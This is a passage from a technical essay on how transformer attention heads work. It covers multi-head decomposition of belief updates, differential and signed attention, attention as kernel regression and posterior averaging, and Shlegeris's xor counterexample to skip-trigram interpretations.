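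A model with only one head should lose only part of the signed pattern, because the embedding can supply the current token's correction. The head is then free to attend at odd distances with reversed OV vectors. At $x = 0.5$, this gives the coefficients 1, −0.5, 0 and −0.125, and the largest missing term is the 0.25 at distance two. At $x = 0.4$, where $\zeta$ is −0.2, the largest missing term is only 0.04. The second head should therefore matter most near $x = 0.5$ and hardly at all just above 1/3, even though $\zeta$ changes sign there.

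### Could one head manage after all?

The argument for two heads assumes that the weights don't depend on the tokens and that the same linear map $f$ reads the belief out of the stream at every position. Without the second assumption, there is a way around the constraint. The alternating sign splits into a part for the destination and a part for the source:

$$(-1)^{d-s} = (-1)^d\,(-1)^s.$$

If the OV vectors reverse direction at odd source positions, they supply the factor $(-1)^s$. One head with ordinary decaying weights, proportional to $|\zeta|^{d-s}$, then gives all the past corrections the right signs relative to one another. The result is correct at even destinations but has the opposite sign at odd ones. The MLP also receives the destination's position code, so it could correct the sign.

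The first step is the weak point. Each OV vector, like the embedding it comes from, is the sum of a token part and a position part, so replacing a 0 with a 1 changes it by the same amount at every position. A reversal would require token and position to interact. Layer normalization allows some interaction because it divides each embedding by a number that depends on both, but that number is always positive.

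So the need for a second head comes from a limit on what attention alone can write into the stream in a form that one linear map can read. A one-head transformer might still predict the process well. The one-head models did worse, evidently because training didn't find the detour. *Settling* (2026) likewise limits its claim about convex hulls to single heads, because later nonlinear layers can produce points outside the hull.

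### One head per decay rate

A single head also fails when parts of a correction fade at different rates, which doesn't happen in Mess3. Suppose a source's transition matrix has the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.3 besides 1. A token's correction then has two components, $a$ and $b$, and after $n$ steps what remains is

$$0.9^n a + 0.3^n b.$$

The ratio of the components is 0.9 to 0.3, or 3 to 1, after one step and 0.729 to 0.027, or 27 to 1, after three steps. If $a$ and $b$ have equal length and are at right angles, the correction is 18 degrees away from $a$ after one step and 2 degrees away after three.

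Following this turn takes two heads. The first has weights proportional to $0.9^n$ and OV vectors along $a$, and the second has weights proportional to $0.3^n$ and OV vectors along $b$. Simplex likewise describes attention as splitting the belief update according to the eigenvalues of the data source. In general, if the weights depend only on position, a layer needs at least as many heads as the correction has distinct rates.

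An attention layer may need more than one head, as the negative rate in Mess3 shows. Eigenvalues can also be complex, for example when three states tend to follow one another in a cycle. The correction then rotates as it shrinks. If it rotates 120 degrees per step, even two heads are not enough, because positive multiples of two vectors can't add up to all three directions. Three heads with OV vectors 120 degrees apart can reach every direction in the plane.

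But the count doesn't say which head does what. Piotrowski and colleagues warn in a footnote that the details of the correspondence break down if the first layer has many heads. Two heads are enough to see why. Take the rates 0.9 and −0.5, and let the heads' weights be proportional to

$$0.9^n + (-0.5)^n \quad \text{and} \quad 0.9^n - (-0.5)^n.$$

For distances 1, 2 and 3, the first expression is 0.4, 1.06 and 0.604, and the second is 1.4, 0.56 and 0.854. Both stay positive at all greater distances. If the OV vectors are $(a+b)/2$ and $(a-b)/2$, the heads together write exactly $0.9^n a + (-0.5)^n b$. The negative rate doesn't require a third head, because the $0.9^n$ term decays more slowly and keeps both sets of weights above zero. Neither head's weights decay at either rate, so someone who looked for an exponential in each attention pattern would find none and might wrongly reject the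 theory. With more heads there are more such mixtures, and it is safer to test the sum over heads of weight times OV vector.

### Opposed heads without any decay

Paired heads also appear in tasks where distance doesn't matter. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies one-layer softmax models that predict the output for a new input from example input-output pairs. A trained two-head model has one positive and one negative head. Their query-key matrices have nearly the same magnitude, and their OV terms sum to about zero.

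Such a pair turns similarity into a signed weight. Suppose there are two examples, one similar to the new input and one opposite to it. The positive head scores them 0.1 and −0.1, which gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The negative head has the opposite scores and therefore the weights 0.45 and 0.55. Since the OV terms cancel, the layer adds the difference, 0.10 times the first example's output and −0.10 times the second's. The part of the average that ignores similarity drops out. (A one-layer model that picks the right name to complete a sentence has a similar division, into an additive and a contrastive head.)

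### Layers built to subtract

Several architectures give a single head negative weights directly. *Differential Transformer* (2024) computes two attention patterns and subtracts one from the other:

$$A = \text{softmax}(\text{score}_1) - \lambda\, \text{softmax}(\text{score}_2),$$

where $\lambda$ is learned. With the patterns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8) and $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights are 0.6 and −0.1. They sum to $1-\lambda$ instead of 1. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights*, use only one set of scores. Their design, Cog Attention, applies the softmax to the absolute scores and then restores the signs. Scores of 2 and −1 become weights of 0.73 and −0.27, where an ordinary softmax would give 0.95 and 0.05. A strongly negative score thus makes the head subtract a source, which in an ordinary head it would merely ignore.

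Lv and colleagues' argument for this is that one head can then copy some sources and delete others, with the sign of the score deciding between them.<br>

Negative weights also let one head avoid the "keep in bay" error from the earlier example, which takes two heads in an ordinary layer. If "in" attends to "keep" with weight 0.5 and "at" attends to it with weight −0.4, and the OV entries for "keep" are 3 for "mind" and −3 for "bay", then the head raises "keep … in mind" by 1.5 and lowers "keep … in bay" by 1.5. It also raises "keep … at bay" by 1.2 and lowers "keep … at mind" by 1.2.

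*Differential Transformer* motivates the subtraction by comparing it to a differential amplifier, which removes noise common to two signals, and its abstract reports that sparse attention patterns emerge. In *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) trained their own version because the original model's trained parameters weren't public. They found that outside the bottom layers, its attention patterns were often less sparse than those of ordinary attention, and a substantial fraction of the context received negative weights. The heads were also less redundant and contributed more evenly. Kong and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes partly from the negative weights.

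Their own method, DEX, complicates this conclusion. It leaves a pretrained model's attention weights non-negative and subtracts a learned projection from the output of selected heads. If the projection is linear, the output matrix could absorb it, so DEX doesn't give a head signed weights over sources. DEX still raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 60.2 to 64.2 across eleven benchmarks, although two benchmarks account for about 90% of the gain.

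Backpack models allow a cleaner test, because nothing after the average can make up for the lack of negative weights. A Backpack stores several fixed "sense" vectors for each word, an underlying transformer sets the weights, and the prediction is a linear function of the weighted sum. In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) prove how far non-negative weights fall short when each word has one sense. Suppose two words have the perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$ as their outputs when each stands alone, and the target for the pair is $1.5u - 0.5v$. The nearest point an ordinary average can reach is $u$, with a squared error of 0.5. Differential weights reach the target exactly if $\lambda$ is at least 1/3. With more senses the advantage should shrink, because ordinary heads can cancel one another, as they do in Mess3.

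In models of about 70 million parameters, differential weights lowered the Backpack's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 24.60 to 23.52. In an ordinary transformer of the same size, they lowered it only from 21.09 to 21.00. This fits Skianis and colleagues' explanation that an ordinary transformer can already subtract through its value and output matrices.

Each control had a single training run. Adding the two patterns instead of subtracting them recovered 28 percent of the improvement, so most of it depends on the subtraction. But negative weights alone weren't enough. Cog Attention put 39 percent of its weight on negative entries and reached a perplexity of 24.72, no better than the ordinary Backpack.

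Removing negative weights from a trained model is a poor way to measure their value, because the rest of the model has adapted to the subtraction. When Skianis and colleagues set them to zero and rescaled the remaining weights, perplexity rose from 23.5 to 350, while a model trained without them was only about 1 point worse. In *XCTFormer* (2026), a time-series model with signed attention, keeping the negative weights improves performance by about 1.3 percent over clipping them to zero.

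If two ordinary heads can subtract, a special layer is useful only when training has trouble finding such a pair. In *Differential Transformer V2*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) assume that training does have trouble, because two output matrices would have to converge to exact negatives of each other. The small models above learned opposed heads without a special layer, but Mess3 requires opposition only in the two dimensions of the belief triangle, and language modelling has no such simple target. In the large language models that Ye and colleagues were still training in January 2026, the differential design had a loss 0.02 to 0.03 lower than an ordinary transformer after a trillion tokens. An ordinary transformer with 50% more heads, added to match the number of parameters, also had a higher loss than the differential design. So did a variant that subtracted heads with different keys and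 values, and its training was visibly less stable.

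## Weights set by content: kernel regression and posterior averages

In the grid walks and in Mess3, a source's weight depended on its position and hardly at all on its token. A head can also weight sources by content, giving a source more weight the better its key matches the query. In statistical terms, the resulting average can be understood both as an estimate of an unknown function from nearby examples and as a mean over hypotheses about which source is relevant.

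### From inner products to distances

In 1964, Nadaraya and Watson each published a method for estimating an unknown function at a new point. It averages the function's known values at other points, with weights that fall with distance. If the known points are $k_s$, the values there are $v_s$ and the new point is $q$, the estimate is

$$\hat f(q) = \frac{\sum_s K(q, k_s)\, v_s}{\sum_s K(q, k_s)}.$$

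The kernel $K$ measures how close $q$ and $k$ are. A common choice is the Gaussian $e^{-\|q-k\|^2/2h^2}$, whose bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

An attention head computes the same formula with $e^{q\cdot k/\sqrt{d_h}}$ as its kernel, an identity from which *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) starts its analysis of layers with several heads. This kernel contains an inner product instead of a distance. But $\|q-k\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|k\|^2 - 2\,q\cdot k$, so

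$$e^{q\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_h}} = e^{\|q\|^2/2\sqrt{d_h}}\; e^{\|k_s\|^2/2\sqrt{d_h}}\; e^{-\|q-k_s\|^2/2\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

The first factor is the same for every source, so it cancels in the softmax. If all the keys have the same length, the second factor cancels too, and the weights are Gaussian in the distance between query and key.

*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) gives this derivation for vectors of length 1 and equates the bandwidth with the square root of the softmax temperature, the number that divides the inner products. A head of 64 dimensions has a temperature of 8 and a bandwidth of about 2.8. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* gives the bandwidth as $1/\sqrt{d_h}$ and concludes that a larger head dimension sharpens the weights. But for fixed inner products, a larger head dimension flattens the weights, because the head divides the inner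 products by a larger number. In a trained model, the lengths of the queries and keys also matter. Doubling both multiplies every score by 4, which halves the effective bandwidth.

Suppose a head has three sources with keys 0, 1 and 2 and values 0, 1 and 4, the squares of the keys. The query is 0.2, whose square is 0.04. The weights are proportional to $e^{-b\,\cdot\,\text{distance}^2}$, where $b = 1/(2h^2)$, so a larger $b$ means a narrower window. Assuming each value has independent noise of variance $\tau^2$, the last two columns split the expected squared error into the squared bias, which comes from averaging over distant keys, and the part due to noise.

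| $b$ | Weights | Output without noise | Squared bias | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.667 | 2.646 | $0.333\,\tau^2$ |
| 1 | 0.629, 0.345, 0.026 | 0.448 | 0.166 | $0.516\,\tau^2$ |
| 4 | 0.917, 0.083, 0.000 | 0.083 | 0.002 | $0.847\,\tau^2$ |

Without noise, the narrow window at $b = 4$ is much more accurate than the wider one at $b = 1$. But it puts almost all its weight on a single value, so most of that value's noise remains in the output. When the noise has a standard deviation above about 0.7, the window at $b = 1$ has the smaller expected error.

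These weights come from distances, but an ordinary head computes inner products, and the keys 0, 1 and 2 have different lengths. At $b = 1$, the corresponding scores are $2qk$, or 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The weights are then 0.21, 0.32 and 0.47, and the output is 2.20. The most distant key receives the most weight because using inner products multiplies each distance-based weight by $e^{bk^2}$ before normalization. This factor is larger for longer keys and cancels only when all keys have the same length. A head can correct this if its keys also contain the square of the number. With the key $(k, k^2)$ and the query $(2bq, -b)$, the inner product is $2bqk - bk^2$. This differs from $-b(q-k)^2$ only by $bq^2$, which is the same for every source. Training can put this square into a token's embedding, so a single layer could use this solution.

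In ordinary kernel regression, the statistician chooses in advance how to measure distance. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that attention instead learns its measure of similarity from the responses it must predict. A head can therefore ignore a large difference between two inputs if that difference is irrelevant to the response.

### A window fitted to the data

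The best window depends on how fast the function changes and how noisy its values are. Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, predicted that training would fit a head's window to both. Each of their sequences contains $n$ examples, each an input with a noisy label, followed by a new input whose label the model must predict. The function from inputs to labels changes with every sequence, so the model can infer it only from the examples. The noise variance $\tau^2$ stays the same, and so does a limit $L$ on the steepness of the functions. (The limit is called the Lipschitz constant: the true labels of two inputs a distance $r$ apart differ by at most $Lr$.)

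The model is a single attention head whose values are the labels. Its score for example $i$ is $x_i^\top M x$, where $M$ combines the query and key matrices and $x$ is the new input. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, Collins and colleagues prove that the best $M$ is a number $w$ times the identity matrix. All the inputs have the same length, so the weights are Gaussian in the distance between $x_i$ and $x$, with $b = w/2$.

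A rough calculation shows what the best window depends on. A window of width $h$ includes labels that are off by up to $Lh$, for a squared error of up to $L^2h^2$. In $p$ dimensions, it contains about $nh^p$ examples, so noise adds about $\tau^2/(nh^p)$. Dividing the sum of these errors by $\tau^2/n$ gives

$$\Lambda h^2 + h^{-p}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{nL^2}{\tau^2}.$$

The best width therefore depends on steepness, noise and the number of examples only through $\Lambda$. The window should widen for smoother functions and noisier labels, and narrow when there are more examples.

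For functions made of two linear pieces and inputs with $D$ coordinates, the theorem shows that $w$ lies between a multiple of $\Lambda^{1/(D+2)}$ and a multiple of $\Lambda^{2/(D+2)}$. With five coordinates, making the functions ten times as steep multiplies $\Lambda$ by 100, the lower bound by 1.9 and the upper bound by 3.7. The theorem doesn't specify the constants in these bounds, so it gives the direction of change over a large range but not the exact width.

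Collins and colleagues tested the prediction on heads trained with five-dimensional inputs. Each experiment varied one of three settings, whose defaults were a steepness of 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.01 and 20 examples. The size of $M$ increased with steepness for both piecewise linear functions and cosines, whether the inputs were distributed evenly or unevenly. During training, $M$ grew more slowly when the labels were noisier and faster when there were more examples. These results agree with the theorem, but the theorem describes the best possible head, so the speed at which $M$ grows is weaker evidence than its final size.

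A further experiment separated the effect of steepness from that of function type. A head trained on affine functions (linear functions plus a constant) of steepness 1 also predicted cosines of steepness 1 well. Heads trained on cosines of steepness 0.1 or 10 did much worse on cosines of steepness 1. The head trained on affine functions had mainly learned a window suited to their steepness.

A window can also have a different width in each direction. If the labels depend on only a few directions of the input, examples far away in the other directions are still useful. Collins and colleagues prove, for linear functions, that the best $M$ ignores the irrelevant directions. The proof requires noiseless labels or exactly two examples, and restricts the possible matrices. In experiments with ten-dimensional inputs, two relevant directions and 50 slightly noisy examples, softmax heads recovered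 the relevant directions even for quadratic and cosine functions.

Heads with linear attention, which use the scores as weights without the softmax, did not. Multiplying $M$ by a constant multiplies all their weights by the same constant, so it can't make the window narrower. The output is

$$\Big(\sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top M\Big)\, x,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. Whatever the examples, this is a linear function of the new input that passes through zero, so it can't represent a constant or a kink. Collins and colleagues prove that for their piecewise linear functions, the error of linear attention stays at least proportional to $L^2$ however many examples there are. The error of softmax attention shrinks as examples are added.

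Linear attention is better suited to linear functions. Earlier work summarized by Collins and colleagues showed that one linear attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent on a linear regression. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* gets a similar result from two opposed softmax heads. When the scores are small, the difference between the two heads' weights is nearly proportional to the scores, so the pair behaves much like one linear head. A softmax layer with two heads can therefore fit a line through the examples, while a single head can only average nearby labels.

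### Weights as posterior probabilities

The same Gaussian weights arise if the query is a noisy copy of one of the keys and the head has to infer which one. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives this derivation and its assumptions. It is a single-author preprint that organizes earlier results, and it credits the Gaussian model to Gabbur and colleagues. The hidden variable is a source position, unlike in Mess3, where it is a state that changes with every token.

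Let $J$ be the hidden source, and let $\pi_s$ be the probability, before the head sees the query, that $J = s$. If $J = s$, the query is $k_s$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the query:

$$\Pr(J = s \mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_s\, e^{-\|q-k_s\|^2/2\sigma^2} \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_s}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|k_s\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \pi_s\right).$$

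The second step expands the squared distance and drops the $\|q\|^2$ term, which is the same for every source. The result equals the attention weight $A_{d,s}$ if $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d_h}$ and the sum of the last two terms in the exponent is the same for every source.

If the true noise variance $\sigma^2$ differs from $\sqrt{d_h}$, the head's weights are too concentrated or too even. With equal priors and key lengths, the odds it gives one source over another are the correct odds raised to the power $\sigma^2/\sqrt{d_h}$. If the variance is twice $\sqrt{d_h}$, correct odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. Training can fix this by rescaling the queries and keys together, which changes the variance of the noise between them. It can't easily fix a variance that differs between sources, because the $\|q\|^2$ term then no longer cancels and the score would need a term that depends on both the query's length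 and the source.

The last two terms are constant if all keys have the same length and all sources are equally likely beforehand. For keys of different lengths, they are constant only if the prior favors long keys in exactly the right proportion:

$$\pi_s \propto e^{\|k_s\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

In the example with keys 0, 1 and 2, $b = 1$ corresponds to $\sigma^2 = 1/2$. The prior that justifies inner-product weights then gives the three sources probabilities of 0.017, 0.047 and 0.936. The head's output of 2.20 for the query 0.2 is therefore correct only if the third source had a 94 percent chance of being the right one before the query was seen. If all three sources were equally likely beforehand, the correct output would be 0.448.

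Chedid also bounds the output error that wrong weights can cause. If no value vector is longer than $B$, the error is at most $2B$ times the total variation distance between the correct and wrong weights, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of sources. Here that distance is 0.446 and $B$ is 4, so the bound is 3.57, while the actual error is 1.76. Because both sets of weights sum to one, the error depends on how far the values are from one another, not on how far they are from zero. Subtracting 2 from every value therefore leaves the error unchanged but lowers $B$ to 2 and the bound to 1.78.

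The derivation also assumes that the query comes from a single source. Suppose a query averages the keys 0 and 2 because both sources are relevant. The query then equals 1, and at $b = 1$ the head gives 58 percent of its weight to the key 1, even though that key was not part of the average.

To interpret the output as well as the weights, one more assumption is needed. The value $v_s$ must be the expected content of source $s$, and the query must not change that expectation once the source is known. Suppose a source's content averages 5 but varies, and the query reveals whether it is currently above or below 5. The fixed value 5 is then wrong in both cases. If the assumption holds, the output is a posterior mean, the average of the sources' expected contents weighted by their probabilities:

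$$c_d = \sum_s \Pr(J = s \mid q)\, v_s.$$

A matching prior exists for any set of keys, so any head's weights can be described as posterior probabilities. This description alone is therefore not evidence that a trained head infers anything. It can be tested when the training data contain a hidden source whose prior and noise are known. The preprint reports no such test and says that its assumptions need not describe trained heads.

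### When the best estimate is not enough

A posterior mean $m$ minimizes expected squared error, and any other estimate $a$ increases that error by $\|m-a\|^2$. So attention is optimal by this measure for estimating the hidden content when all the assumptions hold, but Chedid stresses that predicting the next token is a different problem.

Suppose two sources are equally probable, with values −1 and 1, and the prediction depends on the square of the content. The mean value is 0, which squares to 0, but the correct square is 1 whichever source is right. A head that attends only to a source with value 0 also outputs 0, so the rest of the model can't distinguish certainty about 0 from an even split between −1 and 1. The mean is enough if the values are already the sources' next-token distributions, because averaging those distributions, unlike averaging their logits, gives the correct mixture.

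A summary of the context is predictively sufficient if adding the full context doesn't improve the prediction. In one of Chedid's examples, one of two biased coins is chosen at random and produces the whole sequence. The first coin gives A with probability 0.8, and the second gives A with probability 0.2. Each A multiplies the odds in favor of the first coin by 4 and each B divides them by 4, so the number of A's minus the number of B's is sufficient, and their order doesn't matter.

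If a head weights all positions equally and assigns a value of 1 to A and −1 to B, it outputs the number of As minus the number of Bs, divided by the number of positions, as in the bracket task.

| Sequence | A's minus B's | Head's output | Correct probability of A next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 1 | 1/3 | 0.68 |
| A, A, A, A, B, B | 2 | 1/3 | 0.76 |

Both sequences also end in the same token, so the model must get the length from another source, such as a position code. Whether a head loses information needed for the prediction therefore depends on what else reaches the MLP.

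The average excess loss, compared with an ideal predictor that sees the full context, is exactly the loss from information missing from the summary plus the loss from using the summary badly. Chedid takes this result from Silva and colleagues. Suppose the ideal predictions for two equally common contexts are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), but both contexts produce the same summary. The best prediction from that summary is (0.5, 0.5), which has an average excess loss of 0.368 nats. If the later layers predict (0.6, 0.4) instead, they add 0.020 nats, which is the only part that better later layers could remove.

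### Finding one relevant position

*Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as a model of text in which one word decides the answer, such as the word that makes a sentence positive or negative. Each input is a sequence of random vectors, and the target depends on only one of them, at a hidden position that changes from sequence to sequence. That vector can be found because it is shifted along a fixed direction $k^\star$, and the target is its component along another fixed direction $v^\star$, plus noise. The model is not given either direction. A head solves the task if its keys measure the component along $k^\star$ and its values measure the component along $v^\star$.

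Ordinary linear regression on the whole sequence fails because it must give each position a fixed coefficient. With ten equally likely positions, a relevant vector with variance 1/2, and no noise in the target, the best linear regression has a squared error of 0.474, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero. This small advantage disappears as the sequence grows.

To make the proofs tractable, Marion and colleagues replaced the softmax with an S-shaped function that acts on each score separately. The scores must be scaled so that the relevant one saturates the function near 1 while the others stay close to zero. As the number of dimensions grows, this predictor, with the right directions, becomes as good as one that knows the relevant position. The sequence must stay much shorter than the number of dimensions, because each of the other positions still adds a little noise.

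Marion and colleagues also proved that gradient descent finds the two directions from almost any starting point in a certain set. The set depends on $k^\star$ and $v^\star$, so nobody could choose such a starting point in practice, but in high dimensions a random starting point lies close to the set. In their experiments, training from general starting points succeeded when the scale of the scores decreased gradually. A full transformer layer also learned weights aligned with the two directions.

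Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, brought back the softmax and let the signal be weak, so that even an ideal predictor can't always tell which position is relevant. Measure each vector's component along $k^\star$ in standard deviations and call it $\chi_s$. For an irrelevant position it is Gaussian with mean 0. For the relevant one the mean is $\sqrt{\nu}$, where $\nu$ is the signal strength. Dividing one Gaussian density by the other gives a likelihood ratio of $e^{\sqrt{\nu}\,\chi_s - \nu/2}$. All positions are equally likely beforehand, so

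$$\Pr(J = s \mid \text{sequence}) = \frac{e^{\sqrt{\nu}\,\chi_s}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\sqrt{\nu}\,\chi_{s'}}}.$$

This is a softmax with scores $\sqrt{\nu}\,\chi_s$. With $\nu = 4$, a position at 2.5 standard deviations is $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely to be the relevant one as a position at 0.5. The best prediction of the target is the average of the components along $v^\star$ with these weights. A softmax head can compute this average exactly, and Duranthon and colleagues prove that such a head reaches the lowest possible error. The weights here are actual posterior probabilities, because the data model fixes the prior, the noise and the hidden source.

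Linear attention can't reach this error. Duranthon and colleagues give it weights of $1 + \chi_s$, and its error falls only in proportion to $1/\nu$ as the signal grows stronger, while softmax's error falls exponentially. The gap is wider in a second version of the task, where the relevant position is the one with the largest $\chi_s$. Softmax can then make its error as small as desired for any length, given large enough scores. The formula for linear attention gives an error of 0.34 for two positions, 0.66 for ten and 0.93 for a hundred, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1.

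Part of the softmax's advantage comes from the exponential, which grows fast enough for a relevant position to outweigh many irrelevant ones. The rest comes from dividing by the sum of the weights, which matters when sequences differ in length. Without any signal, the best prediction gives each of $n$ positions a weight of $1/n$. The softmax does this automatically, but linear attention must use one scale for all lengths. For sequences of one, two or three positions in equal proportion, the error is 0.39 for softmax and 0.50 for linear attention. Duranthon and colleagues also tested a slower-growing function with the division and an S-shaped function without it. Both had errors between those of linear and softmax attention, but of these two, only the S-shaped function did worse when lengths varied.

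These results assume unlimited data. Duranthon and colleagues used the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, to calculate the error for a limited number of training sequences. Softmax attention was no longer optimal, but it had a lower error than linear attention in every setting they tried. Heads trained by numerical optimization closely matched the calculation. The model has no learned query because the question is the same for every sequence.

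Duranthon and colleagues reproduce a 2024 comparison by Shen and colleagues, who trained language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Some models used softmax attention, some replaced the softmax with a kernel that takes less compute, and some used recurrent layers. All three types did about equally well on tests of general language ability, but the softmax models were consistently better at finding a fact in a long text. These models have many layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate what a single head contributes.

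### Averaging a chosen few

Sometimes several positions are relevant and should count equally. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) studies this as sparse averaging. Each position holds a vector and a list of $r$ positions, and its output must be the mean of the vectors at the listed positions. The head therefore has to give each listed position a weight of $1/r$ and all others almost none.

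Suppose the list contains four of 1,000 positions. If the query gives the four listed keys a score of 20 and every other key at most 10, the other 996 positions together receive at most about 1 percent of the weight, and each listed position gets almost a quarter. The keys can be only nearly perpendicular, because the other scores just have to be clearly lower. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so the dimension only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of positions.

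Lengthening the list raises the required dimension more. For the four scores to be equal, the query has to satisfy four equations at once, and each equation needs a free dimension unless the keys are specially arranged. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* proves that such arrangements don't help much. To keep the error at most on the order of $1/r$, a single head needs a dimension that grows in proportion to $r$. A head of 64 dimensions can thus pick out a few positions from a very long context, but it can't average an arbitrary selection of thousands. Averaging over all positions is easy because it needs no selection, as the grid walks show.

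These results concern which weights exist. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) studies whether training finds them. It analyzes gradient descent on a one-layer transformer with softmax attention, using random Gaussian tokens and a subset drawn at random for each sequence. It proves that the transformer learns sparse token selection, and gives new lower bounds on the size of a fully connected network that could approximate the task.

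Linear attention can sometimes select positions without a softmax. *Learning and Transferring Sparse Contextual Bigrams with Linear Transformers* (2024) generates text in which the current token determines which few earlier positions matter, and the tokens there determine the next token through a fixed table of transition probabilities. The paper proves that a one-layer linear transformer can recover both the positions and the table from a number of training sequences polynomial in the sequence length, the vocabulary size and the number of relevant positions. In this task, the attention weights can be a fixed function of the current token and the source position. In single-location regression, the head must instead identify the relevant position from its noisy content, and there linear attention falls short.

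## How positions compete for attention weight

The weights for each destination sum to one, so a head can give one position more weight only by giving the others less. In the earlier example with weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625, raising the first source's exponentiated score from 1 to 4 changes the weights to 0.36, 0.18 and 0.45, although the other two scores stay the same.

A source's effect on the output therefore depends on what all the others contribute. Differentiating the softmax gives the effect of a small rise in the score of source $r$:

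$$\frac{\partial c_d}{\partial\, \text{score}_{d,r}} = A_{d,r}\,(v_r - c_d).$$

Raising the score of source position $r$ moves the output towards $v_r$. If $v_r$ is zero, the source adds nothing to the output, but a higher score still moves the output towards zero by reducing the weight on other positions. A token with an empty row in the OV table can therefore suppress the contributions of other tokens.

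### Four strings that skip-trigrams can't separate

Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer model without an MLP as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams that one can read directly from the weights. In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that this is false as a mathematical claim. By his definition, a skip-trigram adds a fixed amount to the logit of a next token when one particular token is current and another is at a particular earlier position. A set of skip-trigrams adds up these amounts, so one earlier token can't change the effect of another.

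His counterexample is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model has to predict the fourth character from the first three. After A, C leads to T and D leads to F, and after B these are reversed. The fourth character is therefore the exclusive-or (xor) of the first two, so knowing just one of them leaves T and F equally likely.

To see that no sum works, let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the amounts that A, B, C and D add to the logit of T minus the logit of F, and let $q$ be the amount from the current token Q. The two strings that end in T require

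$$a + c + q > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad b + d + q > 0,$$

so $a+b+c+d+2q$ must be positive. The two strings that end in F require $a+d+q<0$ and $b+c+q<0$, so the same total must be negative.

Two attention heads can solve the task. The table shows their scores when Q is the current token, and what each source promotes when it receives attention weight. Shlegeris uses far larger scores, but a score of 10 is enough.

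| Source | Head 1 score | Head 1 promotes | Head 2 score | Head 2 promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | nothing | 10 | nothing |
| B | 10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |

On ACQ, head 1 puts more than 99.9 percent of its weight on C, because A and Q have much lower scores, and promotes T. Head 2 puts nearly all its weight on A and writes almost nothing. On BCQ, head 1 puts its weight on B, while head 2 attends to C and promotes F. A and B have no effect on the logits through either head's OV table, but they determine which head attends to C, and therefore whether T or F is promoted.

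The same inequalities show why one head can't do this. A head's effect on the logit difference is a sum of exponentiated scores times OV entries, divided by a positive total. Multiplying everything by that total, including the direct path's contribution, doesn't change which of T and F has the higher logit. The result is again a sum with one fixed amount per source.

Shlegeris notes that even a single head can compute some functions that no set of skip-trigrams can, because competition affects the size of a logit as well as its sign. For any fixed $n$, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can also compute functions that rules over $n$ tokens can't. He built the xor solution by hand, but expected training to find it easily.

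### Whether the weights explain the model

Shlegeris also imagined a language model head that attends to nouns in news articles and promotes related nouns. In a Python file, where the same nouns might appear as variable names, these suggestions would be wrong. The head could avoid them by attending strongly to Python keywords and writing nothing from those positions. If ten nouns with equal scores share all the weight, each gets 0.1. Adding one keyword with an exponentiated score 990 times a noun's reduces each noun's weight to 0.001. The head's skip-trigram table would still list all the noun rules, without showing that keywords suppress them in Python.

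Another participant in the discussion pointed out that competition can also change how repetition affects a rule. Suppose only copies of A and a start marker get noticeable weight. If A has a score of 10 and the marker 0, the first A gets almost all the weight and further copies add almost nothing. If A has a score of 0 and the marker 5, one A gets 0.7 percent of the weight and two get 1.3 percent, so the effect grows almost in proportion to the count.

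It is unclear how often trained language models do this. Participants in REMIX, a Redwood research program, tried to measure how well bigrams and skip-trigrams describe real one-layer models. According to Shlegeris, the description fits "somewhat but not excellently". He gave no figures and said he had seen no persuasive evidence on whether the approximation is useful in practice.

Olah replied that he understands the xor example as competition between skip-trigrams. He had known that they compete for attention but hadn't realized that this could produce such behavior. He compared the tables to tables of protein binding affinities, which remain correct even though a protein that binds more strongly can block another. One has to consider which proteins are present together.

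They disagreed more about what an explanation should refer to. Shlegeris concluded that a model's internals are so closely tied to facts about its data that methods which ignore the data are unlikely to succeed. Olah agreed that data helps, but he was mainly concerned with whether models behave safely on inputs unlike those in training, where an explanation fitted to a narrow set of inputs may fail. He recalled that when he studied language models on arithmetic expressions alone, he saw interesting patterns at once, but on the full range of text the same components were often doing mainly other things. He suggested deriving the narrow explanation from the general one. For example, given all the affinities and a list of the proteins present, one can work out which will block which. The data also makes "keep in bay" an error, since in the tables it is a rule like any other.

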